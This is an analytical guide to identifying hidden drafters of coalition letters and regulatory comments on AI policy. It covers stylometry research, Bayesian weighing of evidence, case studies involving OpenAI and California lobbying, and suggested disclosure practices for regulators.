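The random halves make a match less likely to depend on a few words. With 30 impostors, a candidate with no special resemblance to the disputed text should come first in about 3% of rounds on average. According to *Authorship Verification based on Compression-Models* (2017), the best verification systems in the 2013 and 2014 PAN competitions used versions of this method.

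The meaning of a positive result depends on the impostors, the other writers whose work is compared with the letter. Almost any policy lawyer would match the letter best if the impostors were all novelists, and a lawyer might still match best against start-up founders just by sounding like a lawyer. A test of whether a particular lawyer wrote the letter should include some colleagues from the same firm as impostors, or it may detect only the firm's house style. If one of those colleagues drafted the letter, their writing will match it better than the candidate's, and that result shouldn't be counted as a failure of the method.

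*Authorship Verification based on Compression-Models* points out that suitable impostors can be hard to find for some genres and topics. A docket helps because it contains many letters of the same type on the same subject.

### Tests on policy documents

No validated study of stylometry seems to exist for coalition letters, other lobbying letters, or amicus briefs (arguments that outsiders file in court cases). Some work covers ghost-written student assignments, but the method that Crockett (2023) presents is still in development.

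The closest test is *Detecting Authorship in Political Texts with Inductive Stylometry* (Iakovlev and Littvay, 2026). It used 1,109 reports on American law by 282 analysts at the Congressional Research Service, which writes policy briefings for Congress. Software counted character sequences and placed similar reports near each other on a map, without using the analysts' names. Reports by the most prolific analysts mostly formed separate groups, with an average silhouette score of 0.41. This score runs from −1 to 1 and is positive when documents are closer to their own author's group than to any other.

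Analysts specialise, so the map might have grouped reports by subject instead of by writer. Of Keith Bea's 29 short reports, 27 dealt with emergencies and disasters. But when Iakovlev and Littvay scored the same map by topic, the result was −0.31. In the wider collection, reports by one analyst on different topics were also more alike (average similarity 0.83) than reports by different analysts on the same topic (0.72). This is good evidence that analysts' personal styles remain distinguishable in dry legal prose.

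Their second collection is even closer to hidden authorship. Hungary's ombudsman issued 886 reports under his own name, but each recorded the staff member who drafted it. For some of the eight most prolific drafters, the reports formed clear groups, while for others they were spread across the map.

The method failed on speeches, finding no groups that might correspond to speechwriters in 23 speeches by Donald Trump or 466 by Viktor Orbán, then Hungary's prime minister. Iakovlev and Littvay suggest that editing within a speechwriting office and the speaker's own delivery blur individual styles.

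Coalition letters probably fall between the reports and the speeches. Nobody reads them aloud, but several people may edit them. Iakovlev and Littvay excluded co-written congressional reports, so their results don't show that the method works on a text by several authors. The clear groups also belonged to analysts with dozens of reports, and a map of groups doesn't give an error rate for a single letter.

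A small contribution by a second writer can be almost impossible to detect from style. Manuscripts of *Frankenstein* show that Percy Shelley contributed at least 4,000 to 5,000 of its 72,000 words, or about 6%, but Suddaby and Ross found the novel typical of Mary Shelley's writing. Stylometry might identify the main writer of a coalition letter, but it would miss a company that supplied one crucial clause.

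A template could also cause a stylometric test to identify the wrong author, because it carries its original author's habits into later documents. In 2024 the lawyer Sean Marotta suggested, based on the tone and "familiar turns of phrase" in a Supreme Court brief, that someone more experienced than the consumer fraud lawyer who signed it had written it, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ghostwriters Try Steering Supreme Court Justices Away from Cases* (2024). The file's metadata named Tom Goldstein, a former Supreme Court litigator who co-founded a law clinic at Stanford. ABA Journal's *How ghostwritten Supreme Court briefs are used as a strategy* reports that Goldstein denied writing the brief and said someone at the clinic had probably used an existing template. If Goldstein is right, Marotta correctly recognised the kind of writer, but the metadata named the wrong person.

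### Judges and their clerks

US Supreme Court justices put their names to opinions that their law clerks, mostly recent graduates, may have drafted. Rosenthal and Yoon (2011), in *Detecting multiple authorship of United States Supreme Court legal decisions*, looked for signs of this. Clerks usually stay for one year, so a justice who relies heavily on them should have a less consistent style. Rosenthal and Yoon counted 63 function words in 1,112 majority opinions from 1991 to 2009 and scored each justice's variability:

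$$V=\frac{1}{63(K-1)}\sum_{d,w}\frac{(O_{dw}-E_{dw})^2}{E_{dw}}$$

Here $K$ is the number of opinions and $O_{dw}$ is the number of times word $w$ appears in opinion $d$. $E_{dw}$ is the count expected if the justice uses the word at the same rate in every opinion. The sum covers every opinion and all 63 function words, plus one combined count for all other words. A writer with perfectly steady habits would score about 1.

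Anthony Kennedy, who had a reputation for relying on clerks, scored 4.12, while Antonin Scalia, known for writing his own opinions, scored 3.13. When Rosenthal and Yoon repeatedly drew random sets of opinions by each justice, Kennedy's were more variable than Scalia's in over 99.99% of comparisons.

The difference in consistency is therefore solid, but clerks are only one possible explanation. Some people write inconsistently. Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* scored 3.00, compared with 1.80 for John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty*. Combining the opinions of Scalia and William Rehnquist, who apparently wrote their own, gave 3.29, far below Kennedy's score. Rosenthal and Yoon call their evidence circumstantial, and note that a low score could also mean a justice edits heavily or has clerks who imitate well.

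Another test used function words to try to tell two justices apart. When the choice was between Kennedy and Scalia, the method correctly attributed 92% of Kennedy's opinions and 87% of Scalia's. Between Rehnquist and Clarence Thomas, it correctly attributed only 61% of Rehnquist's and 66% of Thomas's, not much better than chance. An average accuracy can therefore hide pairs of writers whom the method can barely distinguish.

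Later researchers, including Li, Azar and colleagues (2013) in *Using Algorithmic Attribution Techniques to Determine Authorship in Unsigned Judicial Opinions*, applied similar methods to opinions that no justice had signed. *Lifting the American Supreme Court Veil* reports 91% accuracy on 4,069 opinions by 17 justices. In these tasks the list of candidates is complete, and picking the right justice doesn't show whether a clerk wrote the draft.

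*A Statistical Approach to Judicial Authorship* (Bodwin, Rosenthal and Yoon, 2012) directly tested whether writing style can reveal which of a judge's opinions were drafted by clerks. Judge Frank Easterbrook of the US Court of Appeals lets each of his clerks draft one opinion, which he edits, and writes the rest himself. The researchers ranked each year's opinions by how unusual they were for him, using function words, rare words, punctuation and the most common words. He told them which ones his clerks had drafted only after they had finished the ranking, and they eventually identified 32 such opinions.

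They also added one opinion a year by another judge on the same court. These opinions averaged the 26th percentile, where 1 is the most unusual and guessing would average about 50. The added opinion ranked as the most unusual in eight of the 26 years. The clerks' drafts averaged only the 45th percentile. Training the software on known clerk drafts moved their average to the 40th, but the improvement was not statistically significant.

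This is probably the most informative result for detecting hidden authorship, because the researchers knew who had written the drafts. The method could often detect a different judge's writing, but could barely detect a drafter whose work the named author had edited. Easterbrook's clerks had months to learn his style and good reason to copy it, whereas someone drafting for 20 organisations has no single style to imitate. A coalition letter may be easier to attribute in that respect, but it is also much shorter than most judicial opinions, and more people may have edited it.

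### Length, genre and time

Estimates of the minimum text length needed to attribute authorship vary widely. Iakovlev and Littvay note that Burrows designed Delta for texts of roughly 1,500 words or more. *Short Samples in Authorship Attribution* lowers an earlier minimum of about 5,000 words to under 2,000, but only for texts with a clear authorial signal. A few of the novels it tested were not attributed correctly at any length. An investigator can't tell in advance whether a text of unknown authorship will have the same problem.

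Language models do better than word counts on average, and more text helps them too. *AuthBench* (Huang, Zhang and Cardie, 2026) tested 47 neural models on texts in ten languages. The table gives the best result at each text length in tokens (words or parts of words). The equal error rate is the error rate at the setting where false matches and missed matches are equally common.

| Tokens | Equal error rate in verification | Same author found in the top five |
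|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 10.4% | 18.7% |
| 11–100 | 7.8% | 22.0% |
| 101–500 | 6.0% | 43.9% |
| Over 500 | 4.8% | 54.3% |

The test that produced the 4.8% error rate was probably much easier than checking a real policy letter. The texts covered ten languages and nine genres, so many of the pairs by different authors had little in common. A model can tell a Korean social media post from a German novel without using personal style at all. The 10.4% error rate for texts of ten tokens or fewer also suggests that the models used clues other than style, since ten tokens show hardly any of an author's style.

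In the search task, the best model put another text by the same author in its top five only 26% of the time across all lengths, from a pool of 21,808. The best model at searching was not the best at verification, so success at one task does not reliably predict success at the other. *The effect of author set size* found that accuracy falls as the number of candidates grows.

People write differently for different purposes, so a lobbyist's blog posts are a poor substitute for the lobbyist's letters. Suddaby and Ross left Percy Shelley's essays out of their comparison because the essays were so unlike his novels that including them reduced accuracy. Iakovlev and Littvay found that even within one organisation, some analysts' reports split into several groups, probably because short and long reports followed different templates.

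The time between two texts also affects how reliably their styles can be compared. Kiefer, Balthes and colleagues (2026), in *When Writing Style Drifts*, trained a language model to judge whether two German texts from a fan-fiction website had the same author. They report F1 scores, which combine the share of claimed matches that are right with the share of real matches found. The score was 0.90 for reviews written less than a year apart and 0.69 for reviews written nine to ten years apart. If half the pairs matched, answering "same author" every time would score 0.67, though it would produce far more false matches than a model with the same score that claimed matches sparingly. Scores for stories and forum posts fell less, by about 0.08.

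Such models don't always need examples labelled by author. Miralles-González, Huertas-Tato and colleagues (2025), in *One-shot Style Transfer LLM log-probabilities for Authorship Attribution and Verification*, used the probabilities a language model assigns to words, which worked substantially better for verification than prompting models of similar size. But a probability is harder to explain to an official than a table of word frequencies. None of these results come from policy letters.

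### What AI drafting changes

When a language model rewrites a letter, it replaces some of the drafter's stylistic patterns with its own, so a test may miss a real match. Unrelated groups that use the same model may also sound alike, which could produce false matches. Kiefer and colleagues cite early research suggesting that AI help makes different authors' writing more similar and increases false matches.

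Their own data showed no such problem, since verification scores for texts from 2023 to 2025 were not consistently lower than for earlier periods. This is only weak reassurance, because they didn't know which texts involved AI, and policy staff may use it much more than fan-fiction writers, who are often wary of it. *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods* (2026) found that prompting a model to imitate a particular writer does not defeat verification, though losing one's own style is presumably easier than adopting someone else's.

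Investigators could use only reference texts from before November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. These would be more likely to show the candidate's own habits, but they are now at least four years old, and a writer's style changes over time. Investigators could also have several common AI models write letters making the same demands and add these to the impostors. If the disputed letter resembles the AI letters as closely as it resembles the candidate's writing, the match may only reflect the use of the same model.

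Even a perfect detector of AI-written text would show only that a model had produced the wording, not who had instructed it. The owner of a small software firm might use a chatbot to polish her own letter, or a trade association might use the same chatbot to write a letter for her to sign. Both letters could look equally artificial, but only the second has a hidden drafter. A lobbyist could also write the letter without AI. The detector would then correctly find no AI, but the drafter would still be hidden.

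### A protocol for coalition letters

Because nobody has validated stylometry on coalition letters, an investigator has to test it before relying on it. A reasonable protocol would be:

1. Set a minimum length. After removing quotations, standard phrases and signature blocks, require about 2,000 words of the letter's own prose. If less remains, report that the letter is too short to test.
2. Match the reference texts to the letter. Use several policy letters or submissions by each candidate, preferably from within a year or two of the disputed letter, with evidence of who wrote them. Choose impostors who write in the same genre and take the same side, and include some of the candidate's colleagues.
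3. Fix the word list, the measure and the threshold for a match before looking at the disputed letter. Allow "none of these candidates" as a result.
4. Run a blind test on letters of known authorship. Someone else should remove the names and include letters whose drafters aren't among the candidates. Some of the letters should have gone through several editors. The Mississippi attorney general's letter to Google would be a good one to include, because emails showed who had written each part.
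5. Report how often the method named the wrong person, missed the right one or gave no answer. Give separate figures for short letters and for heavily edited ones.
6. Run the chosen method once on the disputed letter and publish the result alongside those error rates, even if it points to nobody.

Finding enough letters of known authorship will probably be the hardest part. Even if a blind test on 20 letters by uninvolved writers produced no false matches, the result would still be compatible with a false-positive rate of about 14%.

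## Deciding whether the evidence identifies a drafter

Testing a method on letters of known authorship gives its error rates. An investigator can't work out from those rates alone how likely it is that a flagged letter has a hidden drafter, because that also depends on how common hidden drafters are.

### Screening a large batch

Suppose that 20 of 1,000 coalition letters have a hidden industry drafter, and that a test catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It would flag 18 of the 20 letters and 49 of the other 980. Only 18 of the 67 flags, or 27%, would be correct, so anyone who published the whole list would make 49 false accusations.

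The same test's flags would be much more reliable if hidden drafters were more common. If the batch had 200 instead of 20, the test would produce 180 correct flags and 40 wrong ones, so 82% would be correct. Nobody knows whether 20 or 200 is closer to the true number in a batch of AI policy letters.

A stricter test would also help. If it wrongly flagged only 0.5% of ordinary letters, the original batch would produce 18 correct flags and about five wrong ones. But an investigator would need to test around 600 control letters without a false match to show that the error rate was that low.

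Even the weaker test is worth running as a first step. It flags 67 letters, few enough for one person to read, and misses only two hidden drafters in the other 933.

### Combining clues about one letter

More often, an investigator starts with one suspicious letter and a particular candidate. Bayes' rule says how far each clue should move the odds that the candidate drafted it:

$$\text{new odds}=\text{old odds}\times\text{likelihood ratio}$$

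The likelihood ratio is how many times likelier the clue is if the candidate drafted the letter than if the candidate didn't.

Suppose, again with illustrative numbers, that the odds start at 1 to 9 (10%) because a trade association is one of about ten organisations with a motive to write the letter. The investigator finds a long passage that also appears in the association's testimony, and judges this to be 20 times likelier if the association was the drafter. The odds become 20 to 9, or about 69%. The file's author field then turns out to contain a fairly common surname, which one of the association's lawyers happens to have. If this clue has a ratio of 5, the odds become

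$$\frac{1}{9}\times 20\times 5=\frac{100}{9}$$

or about 92%.

Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the clues are independent, both among letters that the association drafted and among letters that it didn't. Within each group, finding the copied passage must not make the surname more likely. A footnote with a wrong page number inside the copied passage would fail this condition, because anyone who copied the passage would have copied the footnote too. Finding the footnote would therefore leave the probability at 69%.

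The ratios are also partly guesswork. Halving both lowers the probability from 92% to 74%, and doubling both raises it to 98%. Keeping the original ratios but starting from the 2% in the screening example instead of 10% gives 67%. An investigator should therefore use the calculation to see which assumptions matter, and shouldn't publish "92%" as if it were a measurement. Even if 92% were right, about one in 12 accusations made at that level of confidence would be false.

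### Rival explanations for a match

A control set of unrelated letters shows how often a match arises without any connection to the candidate drafter. It is little help in estimating how often letters with some other connection to the candidate match, and those letters can considerably change the conclusion about who the drafter is.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that the association drafted the letter, a 10% chance that the association and the signatories both adapted a third group's template, and an 80% chance of no connection. A long shared passage would appear 60% of the time in either of the first two cases and 1% of the time if there was no connection. An investigator who overlooks the possibility of a template, and applies the 1% figure whenever the association was not the drafter, will calculate a likelihood ratio of 60 and an 87% probability that the association drafted the letter.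 Including the template lowers that probability to 47%.

More text matches don't solve this, because a shared template would produce them too. The probability that the association was the drafter stays below 50% no matter how many matches the investigator finds. To raise it further, the investigator needs a clue that a shared template doesn't explain, such as a draft from the association's own files that is older than the template.

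At least four rival explanations need checking:

| Explanation | How it produces a match | What could confirm or exclude it |
|---|---|---|
| Shared counsel | One law firm writes for the candidate and for the signatories | The firm's client list; the same wording in its work for other clients |
| Shared template | The candidate and the signatories both adapted a third group's text | The same passage in documents by organisations with no link to the candidate; the email that sent the template out |
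| Public talking points | The signatories borrowed from something already published | An earlier public copy; shared wording that appears in no public document |
| Copying in the other direction | The candidate took the passage from the letter or a draft of it | Dated drafts, and a list of who received them |

A text search can be very misleading when the parties share lawyers. The eight states that sued OpenAI in October 2026 had the same lawyers, and Bernard and Hendrix note that many of the states' accusations echo claims recently settled with Meta. A search starting from Iowa's complaint would lead to the other seven states, and perhaps to older filings against a different company, but the most useful lead is the lawyers. Matching text can also come from public talking points, whose wording may have been available for months. The key phrase in Workday's model bill, for example, had already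 appeared in a public California bill.

### A lobbyist's name doesn't identify the client

An investigator who has excluded all of these and knows which lobbyist drafted the letter may still not know which firm was behind it, because many lobbyists have several clients.

In *Generative Influence*, a report for the advocacy group Public Citizen, Tanglis and O'Grady (2026) searched lobbying disclosures to the US House of Representatives for mentions of AI, data centres and autonomous vehicles. They found 3,570 lobbyists who had worked on these subjects in 2025, for 1,024 clients. There were 6,110 pairings of a lobbyist with a client, so the average lobbyist had 1.7 clients with an interest in AI.

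That average probably understates the problem for hired lobbyists, since a company's own staff normally lobby only for their employer. If half of the 3,570 had a single client, the other half would average 2.4 clients.

Suppose a letter's metadata names a lobbyist with five AI clients, all of whom would benefit from what the letter asks for. If she drafted it for one of them and nothing else is known, each has a 20% chance of being that client. The actual chance is lower, because she may have written it unpaid or for someone whose disclosures don't mention AI. The lawyer whose account name was in the 2023 letter on AI and copyright also had more than one client with an interest in the subject.

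Lobbying disclosures are also incomplete. Tanglis and O'Grady point out that a filing about "energy infrastructure" may concern data centres, and that their search would miss it. Some work never appears in lobbying data. Their example is a consulting firm that represents the Data Center Coalition, a trade group, in discussions run by a regional electricity market operator.

Identifying a trade association doesn't identify a member company either. Meta, Microsoft, Google, ExxonMobil and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz all belong to the AI Infrastructure Coalition, which launched in November 2025. The Data Center Coalition has many of the same members.

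Public Citizen campaigns for AI regulation, and its report describes the growth in lobbying as throttling federal rules. This doesn't affect the counts much, because they come from official filings. Unions, universities, advocacy groups and other non-corporate clients account for 18% of the pairings in those filings, so a client may not be from industry.

### Money, records and testimony

An investigator who wants to name a drafter and a client therefore needs more than the text. Drafts and emails are usually the best evidence, because they can show who wrote which words and on whose instructions.

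Payment records are often easier to get, but they may lead only to an intermediary. In May 2026 the Campaign Legal Center, a government ethics group, complained to the Federal Election Commission about two political committees backed by AI investors. Bloomberg Government's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026) reports the group's allegation that each committee had sent more than 90% of its spending to two Delaware corporations whose official locations were mail centres. The payments came to over $10 million in about four months. If the allegation is right, the committees' reports disclose these payments but not who did the work.

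A payment also doesn't show what the recipient did because of it. *Hall of Mirrors* reports that most nonprofits that commented on the same rule as a recent donor would probably have commented without the gift.

Testimony is strongest when the witness took part in the drafting and has nothing to gain from the answer. A competitor's secondhand claim that a company wrote the letter is little more than a reason to ask more questions.

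### The California Chamber's letter

Testimony can prove who drafted a document, as it did for a comment letter from 18 California legislators to the state's privacy agency. The lead signatory, Jacqui Irwin, confirmed that the California Chamber of Commerce had drafted it. The letter was on Legislature letterhead and asked the agency to redo its AI regulations, according to Bloomberg Law.

Irwin was in a position to know, and she had little apparent reason to make this up, since it made the letter look less like the legislators' own work. The Chamber refused to comment on its role but did not deny it. It is therefore fair to write that, according to the letter's lead signatory, the Chamber drafted it.

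Her confirmation doesn't establish how much the legislators changed or whether the other 17 knew where the text came from. It also doesn't implicate any particular company. A coalition of business groups, representing companies such as Meta, had also urged lawmakers to press the agency. Meta might have seen or edited the draft, but no evidence would have supported a headline saying that Meta wrote the letter.

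Comparing the letter with the Chamber's own submissions might have pointed to the Chamber as a possible drafter, but it would not have ruled out that a legislative aide had borrowed from a public document. Asking the lead signatory was quicker and gave a much better answer.

### The coalition that OpenAI funded

Records and testimony also revealed who funded the Parents & Kids Safe AI Coalition, but they are not evidence about a drafter.

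OpenAI and Common Sense Media had been promoting competing California ballot measures on children's use of AI. On 9 January 2026 they announced they would support a single measure, which Common Sense Media said it had written. The coalition then began asking child-safety groups for endorsements.

On 1 April the San Francisco Standard, a local news site, reported that some of those groups hadn't known of OpenAI's involvement. Gizmodo's *Group Pushing Age Verification Requirements for AI* repeats the Standard's finding that OpenAI had "entirely funded" the coalition. OpenAI did not respond to Gizmodo's request for comment.

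*OpenAI Built a Child Safety Coalition* (Zukas, 2026), a post on a VPN company's blog summarising the Standard's report, gives more detail. Three OpenAI lawyers formed the coalition's political committee on 8 January. Its emails to child-safety groups in February described the measure as "sponsored by Common Sense". OpenAI's name appeared only in a legally required disclosure, in small print on an attached flyer. By March the campaign was instead asking groups to endorse a set of general principles, and the disclosure was gone.

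Two of the 14 organisations listed at the coalition's launch resigned when they learned of OpenAI's role, and another only heard of it when the Standard called. Wilkins reports in *Nonprofit Research Groups Disturbed to Learn That OpenAI Has Secretly Been Funding* that Josh Golin, who runs the children's advocacy group Fairplay, had found out earlier and declined to join.

The state filing that lists OpenAI as the coalition's sponsor, the lawyers' part in setting it up and the groups' own accounts are together strong evidence that OpenAI created and paid for the coalition, and that the coalition's emails did not make this clear. This evidence doesn't show who wrote the principles. Wilkins calls the principles "eerily similar" to legislation that OpenAI had backed, but that legislation may be the ballot measure, which Common Sense Media says it wrote. The similarity therefore can't show whether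 OpenAI's lawyers, Common Sense Media or a public affairs firm drafted the principles.

The word "secretly" also needs some care, because OpenAI had announced its support for the measure in January. When two groups, CITED and Tech Oversight California, circulated a critical letter to lawmakers, LAist's *OpenAI-backed ballot measure draws scrutiny from child safety advocates* described the company as a co-sponsor. In March the privacy group EPIC (2026) and its allies wrote to OpenAI, asking it to withdraw the measure. NBC Bay Area reported that OpenAI was joining forces with the coalition, according to the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *OpenAI Joins Coalition to Help Keep Kids Safe When Using Artificial Intelligence*.

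Anyone following the measure could have known that OpenAI supported it. The groups had a narrower complaint, justified on the evidence, that the coalition had asked for their names without clearly telling them who was funding it. Wilkins's headline also goes too far. It describes OpenAI as having funded the nonprofits' own work, whereas the article describes OpenAI funding the coalition that approached them.

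Gizmodo cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had pledged $10 million to promote the measure, but says it isn't clear how much went to the coalition.

### OpenAI's search for its critics' funders

A year earlier, OpenAI was trying to find out who was behind one of its critics, the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity (CANI). CANI had sponsored a California bill that could have stopped OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit structure. Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder who now runs a rival company, was suing to stop the same conversion.

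OpenAI's lawyer Ann O'Leary wrote to CANI to ask whether it had any connection with Elon Musk. According to Politico's *OpenAI raises possible Elon Musk links to proposal* (2025), she said she was asking because several of CANI's positions "echo themes and language" from Musk's efforts.

This is evidence for the weakest claim on the ladder, and public talking points are an obvious alternative explanation, so O'Leary was right to put the point as a question. Musk had made his arguments publicly in court, and more than 30 former OpenAI employees, along with Nobel laureates, nonprofits and labour groups, had also asked officials to intervene.

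CANI's spokeswoman replied that Musk did not fund the group. She said its funders included Larry Lessig, a Harvard law professor, and the family of Suchir Balaji, an OpenAI engineer and whistleblower who had died the year before. Her wording allows for other funders, but Politico found no other definite sign of a link to Musk.

OpenAI also noticed that CANI's president, Jeffrey Gardner, lived in a house owned by a company called Tesla Place, LLC, and suspected a connection with Musk, who runs the carmaker Tesla. It called Gardner a "prop" used to hide an opponent's identity, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Gets Conspiracy-Brained, Subpoenas Nonprofits*. The homeowners, an elderly couple, told the San Francisco Standard that they had named the company after their street's former name, Tesla Street. "Elon doesn't know anything about it," they said, as The Decoder reports.

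Even without the homeowners' explanation, the name was a very weak clue. A backer who wanted to stay hidden would be unlikely to choose the name of his best-known company, so the name isn't much more likely to appear if Musk was involved. Someone who looks through a person's home, employers and business records will also often find some odd coincidence. The likelihood ratio could easily be one or less. The homeowners' account was also easy to check against an old street map.

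OpenAI later filed a complaint with California's Fair Political Practices Commission, which enforces the state's political disclosure law. In the complaint, OpenAI accused CANI of breaking lobbying rules and having hidden ties to Musk, according to NewsTalk 98.7's *OpenAI Accuses Nonprofit of Violating Lobbying Laws, Ties to Musk*.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, defended the company's subpoena to Encode, an AI governance nonprofit, by saying Encode had sided with Musk in his legal dispute with OpenAI, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*. Encode denied that Musk funded it, and its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, said the documents OpenAI wanted did not exist.

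A subpoena can get better evidence than a reporter's question because lying in response to a subpoena can lead to penalties. But responding can take up a small group's time and require it to pay legal fees, so the subpoena should request only what is needed to test the suspicion. *OpenAI #15*, by thezvi, quotes a statement in which Calvin said OpenAI had asked for all his private communications about SB 53, a California AI bill. Payment records would have been enough to test whether Musk was funding Encode.

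It was fair for OpenAI to want to know who funded its critics, and for child-safety groups to want to know who funded the coalition. The evidence about the coalition was much stronger, though. A state filing named OpenAI as its sponsor, while the public case for a link between CANI and Musk rested mostly on shared arguments and the name of a company.

It is just as easy to read too much into family ties. Alexander Oldham, a Californian with no campaign experience, proposed two ballot measures that would have created state watchdogs for AI companies. He dropped them after it emerged that his stepbrother was a senior employee of Anthropic, OpenAI's competitor, and he said OpenAI had pressured him. SFist's *East Bay Man Scraps Ballot Measures Due to Pressure From OpenAI* (2026) reports that he says he wrote both measures himself, with legal help from chatbots.

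The family tie is a reason to ask whether Anthropic was involved, but it isn't evidence that the company wrote anything. A few years ago, a competent legal text from someone with no legal or political background would have suggested that a lawyer had secretly drafted it. That is a much weaker clue now that chatbots can draft such texts. Oldham's dated chat logs, if he kept them, could help confirm his account.

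### Wording for each rung

The wording of a finding should go no higher up the ladder than the evidence does. A reasonable standard would be:

| Rung | Minimum evidence | Example of wording |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Shared text or traits | A match stronger than any in the control set | "The letter shares a 90-word passage with the association's March testimony." |
| 2. Common source | Long or unusual matches, after excluding quotation from public documents | "The two documents appear to have a common source, whose author is unknown." |
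| 3. A named person drafted it | A draft, an email or a first-hand witness | "Smith drafted the letter, according to its lead signatory." |
| 4. That person acted for a named firm | A contract, payment, instruction or admission concerning this letter | "Smith drafted the letter for the company, which paid for the work." |
| 5. The firm controlled the coalition | Records or testimony about who approved its members, spending and statements | "The company created the coalition and approved its statements." |

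If an organisation's role is known but the individual writer isn't, as with the Chamber's letter, the finding should name only the organisation. If the evidence shows that someone took part but not how much they wrote, "helped to draft" is more accurate than "drafted". Terms like "linked to" and "behind the letter" are best avoided because readers can take them to mean anything from a shared phrase to complete control.

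Under this standard, an investigator can never name a drafter from text evidence alone. This benefits careful drafters, who leave no emails and choose discreet signatories, but the investigator can still publish the matching passages under the first rung's wording and let readers compare them. The restriction seems worth this drawback because the probabilities depend so much on guesses and on rival explanations nobody has thought of.

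Official letters show how to describe an inquiry that is unfinished or has failed. When the Fair Political Practices Commission (2025) told a political committee in Fresno that it was under investigation, it added that "we have not made any determination about the possible violations". An investigator who is still asking questions can say much the same. The Commission's *No Action Closure Letter re FPPC No. 2025-00766; John Maceri* (2026) closed an unrelated case because there was "insufficient evidence to support a finding" of a violation. That wording closes the case without implying that the suspicion was right.

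### A chance to reply

Before publishing a finding, the investigator should put it to the suspected drafter, any firm it names and the lead signatory. The investigator should send them the matching passages and the file data, not just a description of the accusation, so that they can point to a public source or an earlier draft. A week to respond is reasonable for a company with a press office, but a volunteer group may need longer.

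The questions should be specific, because a narrow denial can be true and still leave out a lot. A company asked "Did you write this letter?" can truthfully say no if its law firm wrote it. It is better to ask separately whether the company or anyone working for it drafted the text, edited it, paid for it, circulated it or saw it before the signatories did.

A company's failure to answer questions about who drafted a letter is only weak evidence that the company did. If companies that had drafted a letter ignored such questions 60% of the time, and uninvolved companies ignored them 40% of the time, a failure to reply would have a likelihood ratio of 1.5. It would raise the probability that the company drafted the letter from, say, 69% to 77%.

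If a reply offers another explanation, reporters should check it before publication, even if this delays the story. If the explanation holds up, they should change the finding. If it remains possible but unproven, they should publish it next to the accusation so that readers see both.

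## What regulators can do with detection

An agency is better placed than an outside investigator because it can question everyone who files a submission, and it holds the original files and email addresses that the public never sees. It also rarely needs to prove who drafted a letter, because it has to address the argument either way. It mainly needs to avoid mistaking one organisation's opinion for the independent opinions of twenty.

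### When submissions arrive

The cheapest measure is a question on the submission form. An agency could use something like this:

> 1. Which organisation wrote the first full draft of this submission and, if it was acting for a client, who was the client?
> 2. Did anyone not named on the submission pay for the drafting or for the campaign it belongs to?
> 3. If several organisations signed, did each see and approve the final text?
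>
> Answering is optional, and we will consider your arguments in full either way.

The sample wording refers to the first full draft because a signatory who changed two sentences could answer yes to "Did you write this?" The answer should be an organisation's name, so that no junior employee's name has to go online. A company that had a chatbot write its letter would name itself, since it gave the instructions.

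Regulators have a US precedent for making disclosure questions optional. When the workplace-safety agency OSHA proposed limits on silica dust in 2013, it asked people who submitted studies to name the funders and to say whether any affected party had reviewed the findings beforehand. OSHA stated in the notice that answering was voluntary.

Keeping the question optional also avoids a procedural problem. Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, US agencies normally need approval from the White House budget office before they collect information from the public. The regulations exempt general requests for comment, but only if commenters can get full consideration without supplying specific information about themselves beyond what identifies them. A request with a compulsory question about drafters and funders would probably lose that exemption.

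An optional question still has some force, because knowingly making a materially false statement to a federal agency can be a crime even when the statement is voluntary. A lobbyist can safely leave the answer blank, but risks prosecution by falsely writing that the signatories drafted the letter themselves.

The agency should also keep each file exactly as it arrived. If its website converts Word documents to PDF, it can publish the PDF and store the original with a hash and the time of receipt. To be fair to submitters, the form should warn that files may contain names and tracked changes, since small groups without a lawyer are the most likely to leave them in.

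### During the review

Suppose an agency receives 1,000 submissions on a proposal to license AI models. Software finds 400 copies of one form letter. It also finds that letters from 12 start-ups share six paragraphs with a trade association's submission.

A member of staff should read the shared paragraphs before anyone draws a conclusion. If they quote the agency's own notice or a public fact sheet, no further inquiry is needed. At least seven federal agencies already use AI to help analyse comments, according to Spangher and colleagues, so software may decide which comments staff see first. When the same researchers had language models comment on proposed rules, most of the models agreed with labour unions less than with any other group. Writing comments is a different task from sorting them, but the result is a good reason to check a sample of the comments the software ranks lowest.

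If the match holds up, the agency can write to the 12 start-ups and the association. The letter should show them the shared paragraphs, repeat the questions from the form and give a date for replying. It should also state that sharing text is lawful and that the agency will still consider the arguments. The agency should put the replies in the docket so that other participants can see them. If a reply contains new evidence that the agency wants to rely on, it may have to let others comment on it.

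For a letter with many signatories, the agency can ask a random sample of them whether they approved the text. If eight of 40 signatories had never approved it, the agency would miss all eight about 31% of the time by writing to five signatories, and about 8% of the time by writing to ten. These figures hold only if everyone replies. Organisations with a named contact will probably reply more often than the residents in the South Coast air district case, very few of whom did.

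In most cases, the agency's review can stop at the most basic claims about the letters. If 12 letters share six paragraphs, the agency already has enough reason not to treat them as 12 separate assessments.

### In the decision

A US agency can't disregard a comment just because it suspects a hidden drafter. Its duty to answer significant comments, which the Supreme Court restated in *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association* (2015), depends on the point a comment raises, not on who wrote it.

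For example, a letter might argue that developers of open-weight models can't carry out a proposed safety check because they have no access to copies running on other people's computers. If that is true, the rule has the same defect whether a student or a large AI company points it out. A court reviewing the rule would look for the agency's answer to the argument, and showing that a lobbyist wrote the letter would not answer it.

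But the agency needs to answer the argument only once. In the example, it could write that 12 companies and a trade association argued, in letters with substantial shared text, that the check is impossible, and then explain why it agrees or disagrees. It should not write that 13 organisations reached this view independently. It should still give the 12 signatures some weight, since companies that read and approved a letter have endorsed it.

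Staff should also read what is left of each letter after removing the shared text. If a start-up added two sentences about its own costs, those may be the most useful part of its letter. Staff should be more careful with claims of personal experience in the shared text. If all 12 letters contain the sentence "compliance would cost us a third of our revenue", the agency should ask each company for its own figure.

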